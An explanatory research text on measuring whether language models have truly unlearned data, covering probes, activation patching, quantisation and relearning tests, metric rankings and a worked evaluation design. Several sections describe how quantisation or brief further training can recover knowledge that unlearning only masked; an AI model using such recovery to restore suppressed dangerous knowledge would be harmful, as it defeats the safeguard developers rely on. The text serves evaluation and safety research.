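If a model refuses 60% of questions in the first round and maintains half of those refusals in the second, its refusal rate after two rounds is 30%. The team's own method, ReVa, starts from a model unlearned with RMU and trains its internal representations of forgotten topics to resemble those that lead to a refusal. ReVa had the highest rate after two rounds, nearly double that of the next best method.

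These tests don't justify calling a model's invented answer a "lie". They measure whether its answers are consistent and whether it gives "I don't know" as a response. A model that invents an answer after RMU may simply have damaged representations. A model may also refuse consistently while its knowledge is only masked, so consistent refusal can't replace a test for remaining knowledge.

Two models can both give no dangerous answers, one because it refuses clearly and the other because it writes gibberish. A developer can tell them apart by having the judge sort every answer into one of four groups: dangerous and correct, dangerous-looking but wrong, a clear refusal, or gibberish. If the generation rate falls and gibberish rises by a similar amount, that is a sign that the training has damaged the model.

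## Probes of what the model still knows

A model that refuses every request for a recipe may still contain the recipe. Sampling its answers measures its tendency, which is how often it writes dangerous text in ordinary use, but not its capability, which is whether it could produce the text under other conditions, such as an unusual prompt or a change to its weights. Suppose neither of two models gives a dangerous answer in 30,000 samples, but after brief further training on related text, one writes the recipe in half its answers and the other never does. Only a different kind of test could have told them apart before that training.

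A probe tests for one piece of knowledge or one internal representation. Most probes provide evidence about what the model can do, so their results can't replace a measurement of how often it generates dangerous text.

### Choosing an answer or filling a gap

A multiple-choice test records which of several options the model picks, and a fill-in test has it supply a missing word. A score well above guessing shows that the model can recognise the fact, or complete it when given most of the sentence. Lucky guesses raise the multiple-choice score. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% means it can answer about 20% without guessing.

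A model with a high score might still not write the fact when asked an open question. A low score is weak evidence that the fact is gone, because a damaged model also scores badly, as the NPO model did on hazardous biology.

These questions can also fail to detect that a model was trained on the facts. In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained some image-and-text models with a set of facts about people and others without it, then compared the scores of each model in one group with those of each model in the other. The model that had seen the facts ranked higher about 63% of the time on fill-in accuracy and about 60% on classification accuracy, where chance is 50%.

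### The probability of the known answer

A tester can also give the model the question followed by its known answer and compute the answer's probability per token. A high value shows that the model is likely to write that wording after that prompt. The model may still give the same answer in other words when the value is low.

Three related scores use the known answer differently:

- Truth Ratio is P(correct answer) / [P(correct answer) + P(wrong answer)], where the two answers have similar wording. With probabilities per token of 0.2 and 0.05, it is 0.8. If unlearning makes both answers ten times less likely per token, the loss on the correct one rises by 2.3 nats, but the ratio is still 0.8.
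- Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the model needs before it completes the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.
- Exact memorisation is the share of positions at which the true token is the model's first choice, given the true tokens before it.

A high Truth Ratio shows that the model still assigns a higher probability to the fact than to a similar falsehood, though it might never write either. High extraction strength shows that the model can finish the answer when given the beginning of it, which an ordinary prompt doesn't provide.

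### Linear classifiers on hidden states

At each layer, a model represents every token position as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a linear probe, on these numbers without changing the model. The probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers to predict a label, such as whether a text is toxic or which profession a person has. If it beats suitable controls, the hidden states contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

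If a classifier can detect toxic text from a model's hidden states, that doesn't show that the model will write such text. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text, and the second alone determines the next token. A classifier that reads the first number will always be right, although that number has no effect on what the model writes. Real models don't separate the two functions this cleanly, but the masked model of Wang and colleagues recognised toxic text better than the full-weight model did and wrote much less of it. A model may even need to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it.

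A probe that predicts a specific forgotten fact is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than one that recognises a kind of text. But the probe might learn the facts from its own training examples. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues specify test examples about people who don't appear in the probe's training data. They also call for comparisons with probes trained on random labels and on a reference model's hidden states. They interpret success as evidence that the information remains in the model, not that the behaviour has been recovered.

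A failed probe is informative only if the same probe succeeds on a model known to have the information. In these experiments, the probe also failed on the model trained on the facts. That model's forgetting scores at the two layers tested were 0.993 and 0.996, where 1 means that the probe recovered nothing. The reference model scored 0.984 and 0.993. The similarly high scores of the unlearned models are therefore no evidence that unlearning worked.

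Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *OpenUnlearning* with a different probe, which passed hidden states from a middle layer through an output layer trained without the forget set. The probed models performed poorly on every measure, so the team left probing out of its ranking of metrics.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model can use the information in a hidden state. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, transferred hidden states between models trained on TOFU:

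1. The original model, which trained on all the facts, reads a question with its true answer. The team records the log-probability of the words that state the fact.
2. At one layer, they replace the hidden states used to predict those words with the reference model's. The original model's remaining layers then run as usual, and the team records how far the log-probability falls.
3. They repeat this with the unlearned model's hidden states.
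4. They divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2 and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

The final score averages this ratio over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the reference model's hidden states caused a larger fall. It leaves out layers where that fall was 0.05 nats or less. A score of 0 means the fact is fully recoverable, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference model. As a check, the team scored 1-billion-parameter models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set and got 0.15 and 0.50 respectively.

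In one example, the team trained a model to prefer "I don't know" to the fact that an author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference model's hidden states lowered the log-probability by 1.299 nats per token, and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the information was still there. A simpler method, the logit lens, uses the original model's output layer to convert each hidden state directly into token probabilities. It gave a score of 0.80, suggesting that most of the information was gone. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can change the form of the hidden states so that the output layer can't decode them, while the original model's later layers still can.

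An average over all questions can hide large differences between question types. In another model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions had a mean score of 0.62, while every other type scored below 0.05.

A low score shows that the original model can recover the fact from the unlearned model's hidden states. It doesn't show that the unlearned model can recover it with its own later layers, or that a user could get it with some prompt. Anyone who has the original model could ask that model for the fact directly. The method also depends on short answers with an identifiable fact, and Lee and colleagues leave open how it would work on longer text, such as a recipe with many steps.

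### Storing the weights less precisely

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a small set of permitted values, so the model needs less memory. With 4 bits per weight, there are at most 16 values. Rounding can undo unlearning if unlearning changed the weights only slightly. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the nearest permitted values are 0.5 and 0.6. The old and new weights both round to 0.5, so the change disappears.

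Rounding a model's weights (quantisation) adds no information about the forget set, so if the forgotten answers return, the model probably still contained them. As a control, Chen and colleagues count a rise as recovery only if answers to unrelated questions don't change by a similar amount. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model appeared, by a privacy measure from MUSE, to have unlearned its data until quantisation reversed the result.

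If quantising the model doesn't bring the knowledge back, the knowledge may still be there, because quantisation mainly reverses unlearning done at low learning rates. A lower score after quantisation doesn't show further forgetting, since rounding the weights can also damage the model's writing.

Quantisation is the probe closest to ordinary use, because people often run quantised models. A developer who plans to offer a 4-bit version can directly measure how often that version generates the dangerous text.

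### Brief further training

In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model further on part of the forget set or on related text, and measure how quickly it starts giving the unlearned answers again. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a consistent finding that training on a small amount of data can rapidly restore much of what a model had unlearned.

Any model can learn from new data, so the unlearned model's result must be compared with that of a reference model given the same training. Suppose the reference model's accuracy rises from 10% to 30% and the unlearned model's rises from 10% to 70%. The extra 40 points are evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge. If both had reached 30%, the test would have given no evidence of this.

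*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) uses further training data that gives no direct information about the test questions, which makes it harder to dismiss recovered answers as new learning. Recovering the answers still doesn't show that the model would have written them before the extra training.

A model can also resist recovery because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. When Chen and colleagues compared ten unlearning methods, gradient ascent had the best combined score for resisting recovery attempts and other attacks, at 0.88 out of 1, but the model's score for general ability fell from 0.42 to 0.07.

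### How researchers tested the metrics

These tests can give conflicting results for the same model, so Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on models whose training they controlled. They trained 30 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented as the original answers, reworded answers or biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts. For some of these, they used wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities instead, so that a metric couldn't score well by detecting only the format. They also varied the learning rate and length of training.

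They called a metric faithful if it scored the models that had seen the facts higher than those that had not. They measured this as the share of the 900 possible pairs, one model from each group, that the metric ranked correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

The team then took about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their general ability and that the metric classified as unlearned. They quantised these models or trained them briefly on the forget set, and computed

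quantisation stability = the smaller of 1 and (score before / score after)

relearning stability = the smaller of 1 and (reference model's gain / unlearned model's gain)

If quantisation raises a knowledge score from 0.2 to 0.4, the stability is 0.5. The overall figure combines faithfulness and stability using harmonic means, so a single low value reduces it sharply.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
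|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability, reworded answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE), reworded | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership test, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
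| Word overlap after a forced opening | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership test, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership test, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Membership tests use a model's token probabilities to estimate whether it trained on a text. A forced opening makes the model begin its reply as if it had agreed to answer.

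Probability, which is the loss on the known answer in another form, comes sixth. It ranks 82% of the pairs correctly, but its stability under quantisation is only 0.60. The loss is therefore a mediocre measure even of what the model still knows.

Here, a metric is faithful if it detects whether a model was trained on the facts. A model trained only on biographies might have learned a fact but not give it when asked a question. Word overlap could then be low because the model doesn't write the fact, yet the low score would count against the metric. None of the twelve metrics is a generation rate, so the ranking doesn't show which of them best predicts one.

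### Where later rankings disagree

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues extended this design to 20 metrics, again using 30 models in each group, and tested stability on 150 unlearned models. Their own patching score ranked first at 0.951 overall, followed by the logit lens at 0.902 and extraction strength at 0.875. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ranked 13 metrics on a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, ranked first at 0.950, and ROUGE-L ranked second.

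Extraction strength is the best metric based only on a model's outputs in both text studies, but the image study didn't include it. Seven metrics appear in all three:

| Metric | Overall: Dorna and colleagues | Overall: Lee and colleagues | Overall: Chen and colleagues | Relearning stability, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.43, 0.23, 0.99 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70, 0.64, 0.79 |
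| Membership test, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.62 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.48, 0.20, 0.96 |
| Membership test, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.56 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.57, 0.52, 0.70 |
| Membership test, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.30 |

The largest disagreements concern Truth Ratio and word overlap, and most of the difference comes from relearning. Lee and colleagues changed the stability formulas because the older ones gave full marks to a metric whose score fell. Quantisation can lower word overlap just by damaging the model's writing. Their relearning formula is

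stability = 1 − |unlearned gain − reference gain| / (|unlearned gain| + |reference gain|)

The new formula is more lenient towards fast recovery than the older one. If the unlearned model gains twice as much as the reference model, the older formula gives 0.5 and the new one gives 0.67. Its treatment of fast recovery therefore can't explain why the stability of word overlap fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to unlearned models recovering much faster than the reference model learned. On their formula, 0.20 would correspond to a gain about nine times the reference model's. Some of the fall may also come from models that gained less than the reference model, which the older formula didn't penalise, or from differences between the sets of models.

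Chen and colleagues' quantisation figures are hard to compare with the others because their formula uses forgetting scores instead of knowledge scores. If quantisation raises a knowledge score from 0.05 to 0.10, Dorna and colleagues' formula gives the metric a stability of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' formula uses the corresponding forgetting scores, which fall from 0.95 to 0.90, and gives a stability of about 0.95. Their formula therefore favours metrics that start with a knowledge score near zero.

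One possible reason BLEU and ROUGE-L also did so well under relearning is that the models had little target knowledge to recover. In the comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on the facts had a ROUGE-L score of 0.242 on the forget set, compared with 0.207 for the reference model. Chen and colleagues caution that these metrics may depend on how closely the generated wording matches the known answer. *ReLearn* (2025) makes a related criticism of ROUGE-L.

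The patching result also needs independent replication, because its inventors ran the comparison and used only TOFU. Its lead in faithfulness is small, with patching ranking about 874 of the 900 pairs correctly and Truth Ratio about 852. Patching also has an advantage over most of the other metrics because it uses a reference model directly. That alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since membership tests adjusted with the same reference model scored only 0.69 to 0.79 overall.

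### Whether relearning is a fair test

A model's word overlap with the forgotten answers may be low before further training and high afterwards, and both scores may describe its output correctly. Under the relearning test, the change still counts against word overlap as a metric, because the low score did not indicate what the model could recover. This criticism is reasonable if word overlap is used to measure capability, but not if it is used to measure ordinary output.

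Leaving relearning out changes the rankings considerably. In the figures of Dorna and colleagues, Truth Ratio and extraction strength then tie at 0.93 on the harmonic mean of faithfulness and quantisation stability, and word overlap (0.85) moves well ahead of probability (0.69). The same calculation for Lee and colleagues gives 0.971 for Truth Ratio, which came sixteenth in their full ranking, and 0.969 for patching. Much of patching's apparent advantage therefore depends on including relearning in the score.

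*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that tests should add as little new information to the model as possible and reflect how people will use it. On this view, relearning is a poor test for a chatbot whose users can't change its weights. If the developer only wants less abuse in ordinary conversations, the model can relearn quickly and still have a low generation rate there.

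The argument is much weaker once anyone can download the model, because users can then train it further. How much the model adds to the danger depends on what data they need for that training. Someone who must already have the full recipe to restore it gains little from the model. But if general chemistry text is enough, the model supplies the missing steps, and its low generation rate before the further training understates the danger. If the developer must delete private records, any information about them that remains in the model matters even if nobody ever retrains it.

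A developer might also restore some of the forgotten answers by accident while updating the model for an unrelated purpose. Dorna and colleagues class training on unrelated data as a benign change, which shouldn't reverse a finding that unlearning worked. They recommend saving tests that alter the weights for a final audit before release, because these tests require more resources and outside auditors may not have access to the weights. A developer who keeps updating the model would have to measure the generation rate again after each update, even if users can't train it.

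## Comparison with a model that never saw the text

A low generation rate doesn't show that a model has lost a text. A model that never saw the text will sometimes guess its content, as the leak@k results showed, so the rate needs a baseline. The baseline is the rate for the reference model, which developers train in the same way as the original but without the forget set. If an unlearned model names an invented novelist's home town in 5% of its answers and the reference model names it in 0.1%, the unlearned model has probably kept something. A rate of zero can also be informative, since a model that never makes the most obvious guess may have learned to avoid it.

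### What it means to match the reference model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the aim is to match a reference model. Training is partly random, so retraining without the forget set could produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining. It is approximate if

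distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

where the tester chooses the distance and the tolerance τ. The distance can compare the models' parameters, or their answers to a set of prompts under a stated decoding rule.

One strict version requires that, for every possible outcome,

P(outcome, unlearned) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, retrained) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1, δ is zero and retrained models give a certain answer 10% of the time, unlearned models must give it between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. Never giving it would break the rule just as giving it too often would.

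Directly checking whether a model behaves as if it never saw the text takes many models. Guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 model copies, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for language models. For TOFU, their benchmark about invented authors, they designed a test that needs only one reference model.

### Truth ratio and forget quality

The test starts with a score for each question in the forget set:

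truth ratio = (average probability per token of five wrong answers) / (probability per token of a reworded correct answer)

Probability per token here means exp(−loss). For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the reworded correct answer gives historical fiction as her primary literary genre, and one wrong answer puts romance in the same sentence. If a model gives the correct version 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no idea might give both 0.4, for a ratio of 1. A low ratio therefore suggests that the model knows the fact. (The Truth Ratio in the previous section has the correct answer on top, so there a high value suggests knowledge.)

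Maini and colleagues use a reworded answer because training on the original wording can inflate its probability. They then compare the two models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

1. Compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question under the unlearned model.
2. Do the same under the reference model.
3. For each possible value x, find the share of ratios at or below x in each model. The largest gap between the two shares is D.
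4. Convert D to a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

With n questions for each model, their formula for the last step simplifies to

p = 2 × exp(−n × D²)

This p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detected difference.

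The result depends on the number of questions. Suppose 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8, compared with 40% of the reference model's, and the gap is no larger at any other value, so D is 0.3. With the 40 questions about two authors, p is 0.055 and the model just passes. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the same gap gives a p of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the model fails. A pass on two authors is weak evidence that the models match.

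Maini and colleagues checked the test on three versions of Llama 2 7B that had not gone through unlearning. These are their p-values against the reference models:

| Model | 20 authors | 10 authors | 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Never trained on TOFU | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Random weights | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

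The second model never saw any of the authors, yet it fails at the 5% level for the two larger forget sets. The reference models had trained on the remaining authors, which probably taught them how TOFU's answers are phrased. A suitable baseline must therefore have the rest of the original model's training but never have seen the forget set. The last column also shows that a low p-value doesn't identify what is wrong, because the model that knew everything and the model with random weights got the same score for two authors.

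### Better scores without forgetting

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a case where forget quality improved while the model kept giving the original answers. They used gradient ascent to try to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two TOFU authors. Forget quality, reported as the logarithm of the p-value so that zero is a perfect match, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But when they asked about the occupations of one author's parents, the model still repeated the original answer word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer.

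The reworded answers had become about as likely as they were under the reference model, but the original wording was still very likely. When Cho and colleagues recalculated forget quality with the original answers, it fell to −31.05. A possible reason is that gradient ascent makes only small updates on answers that a model has memorised almost perfectly, so the run may have ended before those answers became much less likely.

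The paper describes these figures as base-10 logarithms, but −31.05 is too low to be one for a test on 40 questions. Even if the two sets of ratios didn't overlap at all, the formula above would give about −17, and an exact calculation about −23. A natural logarithm could be as low as −31.05. The value −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007 if the logarithms are natural and about 0.00001 if they are base 10. Both are below 0.05, so a developer who used the test to pass or fail models would have rejected this one. The example shows that a rising forget quality can't be read as partial forgetting, but it doesn't show that the test would have approved the model.

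Another of their results is closer to a false pass. A model trained with a method called inverted hinge loss reached nearly the best possible forget quality on 20 authors and kept a high score for general ability. When they asked it about the profession of a forgotten author's father, it repeated the word "the". Maini and colleagues had warned that a model writing gibberish might assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so get a good forget quality. Maini and colleagues relied on the general ability score to catch this, but that score leaves out the forget set, where this model broke down.

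### Comparing answers in both directions with FADE

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed list of answers, called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). Both models answer each question, and each then assigns a probability to the other's answers:

FADE = average of ln(P_ref / P_unl) over the reference model's answers + average of ln(P_unl / P_ref) over the unlearned model's answers

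P_ref and P_unl are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to a whole answer. Each average is a KL divergence. The first is large when the unlearned model rarely gives answers that the reference model would give, and the second is large when it gives answers that the reference model wouldn't. If the models match exactly, both are zero.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one dangerous and one harmless, and the reference model gives the dangerous one 10% of the time by inferring it from other data.

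| Model | Chance of the dangerous answer | Average over the reference model's answers | Average over the model's own answers | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| After mild suppression | 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| After strong suppression | 1 in 10 million | 1.29 | 0.11 | 1.39 |

The strongly suppressed model almost never gives the dangerous answer, but it is further from the reference model than the original model is. It is therefore a failure for a developer who has to delete data, but the best of the three models for one who wants to prevent harm.

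Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, without top-p or top-k. They also computed FADE between reference models trained with different random seeds, to measure how much models differ by chance alone. None of the five methods they tested on TOFU came close to that baseline. DPO and NPO often levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from the reference model as training went on.

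They published exact figures from before and after unlearning only for image models trained to forget a painter's style. For Monet, FADE was 0.27 between two reference models, 84.4 before unlearning, and between 171.6 and 334.7 after it, depending on the method. All four methods increased FADE for all three painters tested, even though two of the methods almost always kept a classifier from recognising the style.

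The TOFU scores reflect differences like those in the answers about one author's father. One reference model's most likely answer, with a probability of about 30%, was that he was a professional videographer. The DPO model gave that sentence a probability of less than 1 in a million, and its own answers included a refusal that the reference model would almost never write. The gradient ascent model produced one repeated word in all 100 samples.

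A large FADE score doesn't show that a model has kept dangerous knowledge, because refusals, gibberish and harmless changes of wording all increase it. A single reference model is also a poor guide to how often any particular answer should appear. Two other reference models, trained with different seeds, assigned probabilities of 6% and 0.2% to the videographer answer.

An unlearned model can also have a small FADE score and still occasionally give dangerous answers. If it gives one once in 1,000 samples and the reference model does so once in a billion, the difference adds only about 0.014 to FADE. A set of 100 samples from the unlearned model has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous answer. FADE therefore can't replace a direct count of dangerous answers, and it covers only the prompts in the test.

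### Facts that other sources also contain

Deleting a document shouldn't remove facts that the model also learned elsewhere. If a newspaper withdraws an article about an earthquake, a model can still describe the earthquake using what it learned from an encyclopaedia. To test this, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) created DUSK, a benchmark of 120 invented professors described in five documents. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, which are written in different styles, such as an interview or a career timeline. Each document also describes 12 professors who appear in none of the others.

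They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried to make it forget one. The reference model trained only on the other four. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in another document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Reference model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
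| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

The reference model lacked the facts that were only in the deleted document and kept nearly all the shared ones. None of the nine method variants came close to doing both. They scored from 24.3 to 55.1 on the facts they should have forgotten, and from 33.5 to 74.0 on the shared facts. Some of the loss of shared facts is due to the experiment's design, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each run only once its score on facts from the other documents fell below 70. Stopping earlier would probably have preserved more shared facts, but also more of the deleted document.

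DUSK also shows a problem with an easier baseline, the loss on new text that neither model was trained on. After ideal unlearning, the deleted document should still be easier to predict than new text, because 60 of its 72 professors also appear in the other four documents, which remain in the training data. A developer who raised the loss on the whole document to the level of new text would suppress facts that the model should retain.

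### The cost and limits of retraining

According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers use unlearning mainly to avoid that cost, and a developer who could afford to train a full reference model could release that model instead.

Researchers therefore usually leave the forget set out of only the last stage of training. *TILDE* (2026), a paper on unlearning in image models, describes building the reference model as the main practical difficulty with FADE. Its reference models are versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a collection of styles with one painter's style left out. But Stable Diffusion had almost certainly been trained on Van Gogh's paintings already, so the comparison isolates only what the fine-tuning added. TOFU avoids this problem because the authors described in its dataset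 are invented. If a weapon recipe were in the pretraining data, the comparison would require a reference model pretrained without it.

A model retrained from scratch without a text may still be able to reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained again. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the team also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

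Liu and colleagues traced the remaining completions to near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments, and predictable patterns such as counting. The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to rare text. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different copies. But a model could also learn a widely copied recipe from near-copies left in the training data, so before training a reference model, a developer has to decide which near-copies belong in the forget set.

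### Deleting data and preventing harm

A reference model can also work out dangerous content from permitted sources. If several chemistry textbooks together contain the steps of a recipe, a model that never saw the recipe may still be able to write it. A developer whose model matched this reference model would satisfy a request to delete the recipe's text, but people could still get the recipe from the developer's model.

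Yoon and colleagues therefore distinguish deleting specified data from enforcing a policy about what a model may do. To stop a model from helping with bombs, a developer has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also some general chemistry, and can't make that decision from a list of training documents. Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as a test of reduced capability, because it scores models on dangerous subjects and doesn't test whether they resemble models retrained without particular data.

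When the aim is to prevent harm, the standard is an absolute limit on how often the model generates the dangerous text. If the reference model exceeds that limit, the developer has to remove other sources as well, or train the model to refuse, which makes it behave less like the reference model.

A reference model is still useful for finding where the danger comes from. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems, which might stop answering those problems but keep a general skill it learned from them. Similarly, a model trained on weapon recipes might learn to plan syntheses that none of the recipes describe. If it does this much more often than the reference model, the recipes are the likely source, even if it never repeats one.

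Suppressing an answer far below the reference model's rate can reveal what the developer removed, which is a problem when the data is private. When prompted for Van Gogh's style, the image models made to forget it often produced pictures in no particular style, while the reference models produced some other recognisable style. Cho and colleagues point out that this reveals which painter the developer removed. A refusal to discuss one private person could reveal a deletion request in the same way. This matters much less for a weapon recipe, since developers usually say openly that they forbid such requests.

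## A complete test, worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer finds that a document collection used in the last stage of a chat model's training contained instructions for making several dangerous chemicals. The developer puts those documents in a forget set and trains the model with a forget objective, which raises the ordinary loss on the forget set from 1.8 to 3.2 nats per token. The developer has yet to test whether the model now writes such instructions less often. The developer, model and results are invented, but the methods and the figures attributed to named works are real.

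### The claim, stated in advance

Before sampling any answers to the test prompts, the developer writes down what would count as success:

- On 3,000 held-out prompts, sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off, the treated model's generation rate is at least 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the original model and of a model given neutral training.
- On 3,000 harmless chemistry questions, the treated model's share of correct answers is at most 2 percentage points lower than theirs.

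The developer splits the prompts by fact rather than by sentence. In a pilot on other prompts, the original model's rate was 3% to 4%, so a drop of 1.5 percentage points would remove a large part of it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering the harm categories, detectable rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. Otherwise a developer could try several temperatures and judges and report the best result. The rule for when to stop unlearning should be registered too. *MUSE* stopped unlearning at the first epoch in which the model's score on retained knowledge fell below the reference model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. A developer who instead picks the version that scores best on the test prompts has used those prompts for training.

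The pilot also shows whether the test is large enough. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

### The models to compare

| Model | How the developer makes it | What comparing it with the treated model can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No further training | The rate was already this low |
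| Neutral training | The same number of steps, learning rate and retain set, with harmless text in place of the forget set | Any further training would have lowered the rate as much |
| Reference | The last stage of training repeated without the dangerous documents | The remaining dangerous answers come from those documents |

The developer can rule out the third explanation only if the treated model's rate is no higher than the reference model's. Training a reference model is practical here because the documents appeared only in the last stage of training.

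Neutral training can look like unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA* (2024), plain further training on retained data gave perplexities closest to the retrained model's on several sets of text, but privacy tests showed that this was not true unlearning. Neutral training can also damage a model. In the sample continuations of Harry Potter passages in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), the model with ordinary fine-tuning continued one passage fluently but filled another mostly with "ikea", while the model with gradient ascent just repeated "Harry".

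Ordinary training on neutral text may be too weak a control, because gradient ascent keeps making large updates after the target text has become unlikely. A stricter control applies the same forget objective to harmless documents on an unrelated subject. If that also lowers the rate of dangerous answers, the drop is probably due to general damage to the model.

For a fourth comparison, which takes almost no work, the developer can give the original model a system prompt that tells it not to discuss the chemicals. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that simple prompts could compete with fine-tuning on a Harry Potter unlearning benchmark. Adding an unrelated prompt also lowered performance significantly, so this comparison needs a control that uses a system prompt of similar length on another subject.

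### Why prompts matter more than samples

The developer can collect 30,000 answers from each model. These could be 100 answers to each of 300 prompts or 10 answers to each of 3,000. The second design gives much more precise estimates, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if knowing one answer's label doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all answers to a prompt get the same label. Suppose the judge flags 8% of all answers as dangerous and ρ is 0.3. Once one answer to a prompt has been flagged, the chance that another answer to it will be flagged is 36%. With m answers per prompt and N answers in total,

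design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

equivalent number of independent answers = N / design effect

| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval around an observed 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 100 answers each | 30.7 | about 980 | 6.3–9.7% |
| 3,000 prompts, 10 answers each | 3.7 | about 8,100 | 7.4–8.6% |
| 30,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 1 | 30,000 | 7.7–8.3% |

With 300 prompts, the equivalent number cannot exceed 300/0.3, or 1,000, however many answers the developer samples. If the observed rate fell from 8% to 5.5%, the 95% interval for the fall would be 0.3 to 4.7 points with 300 prompts and 1.7 to 3.3 points with 3,000.

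A correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

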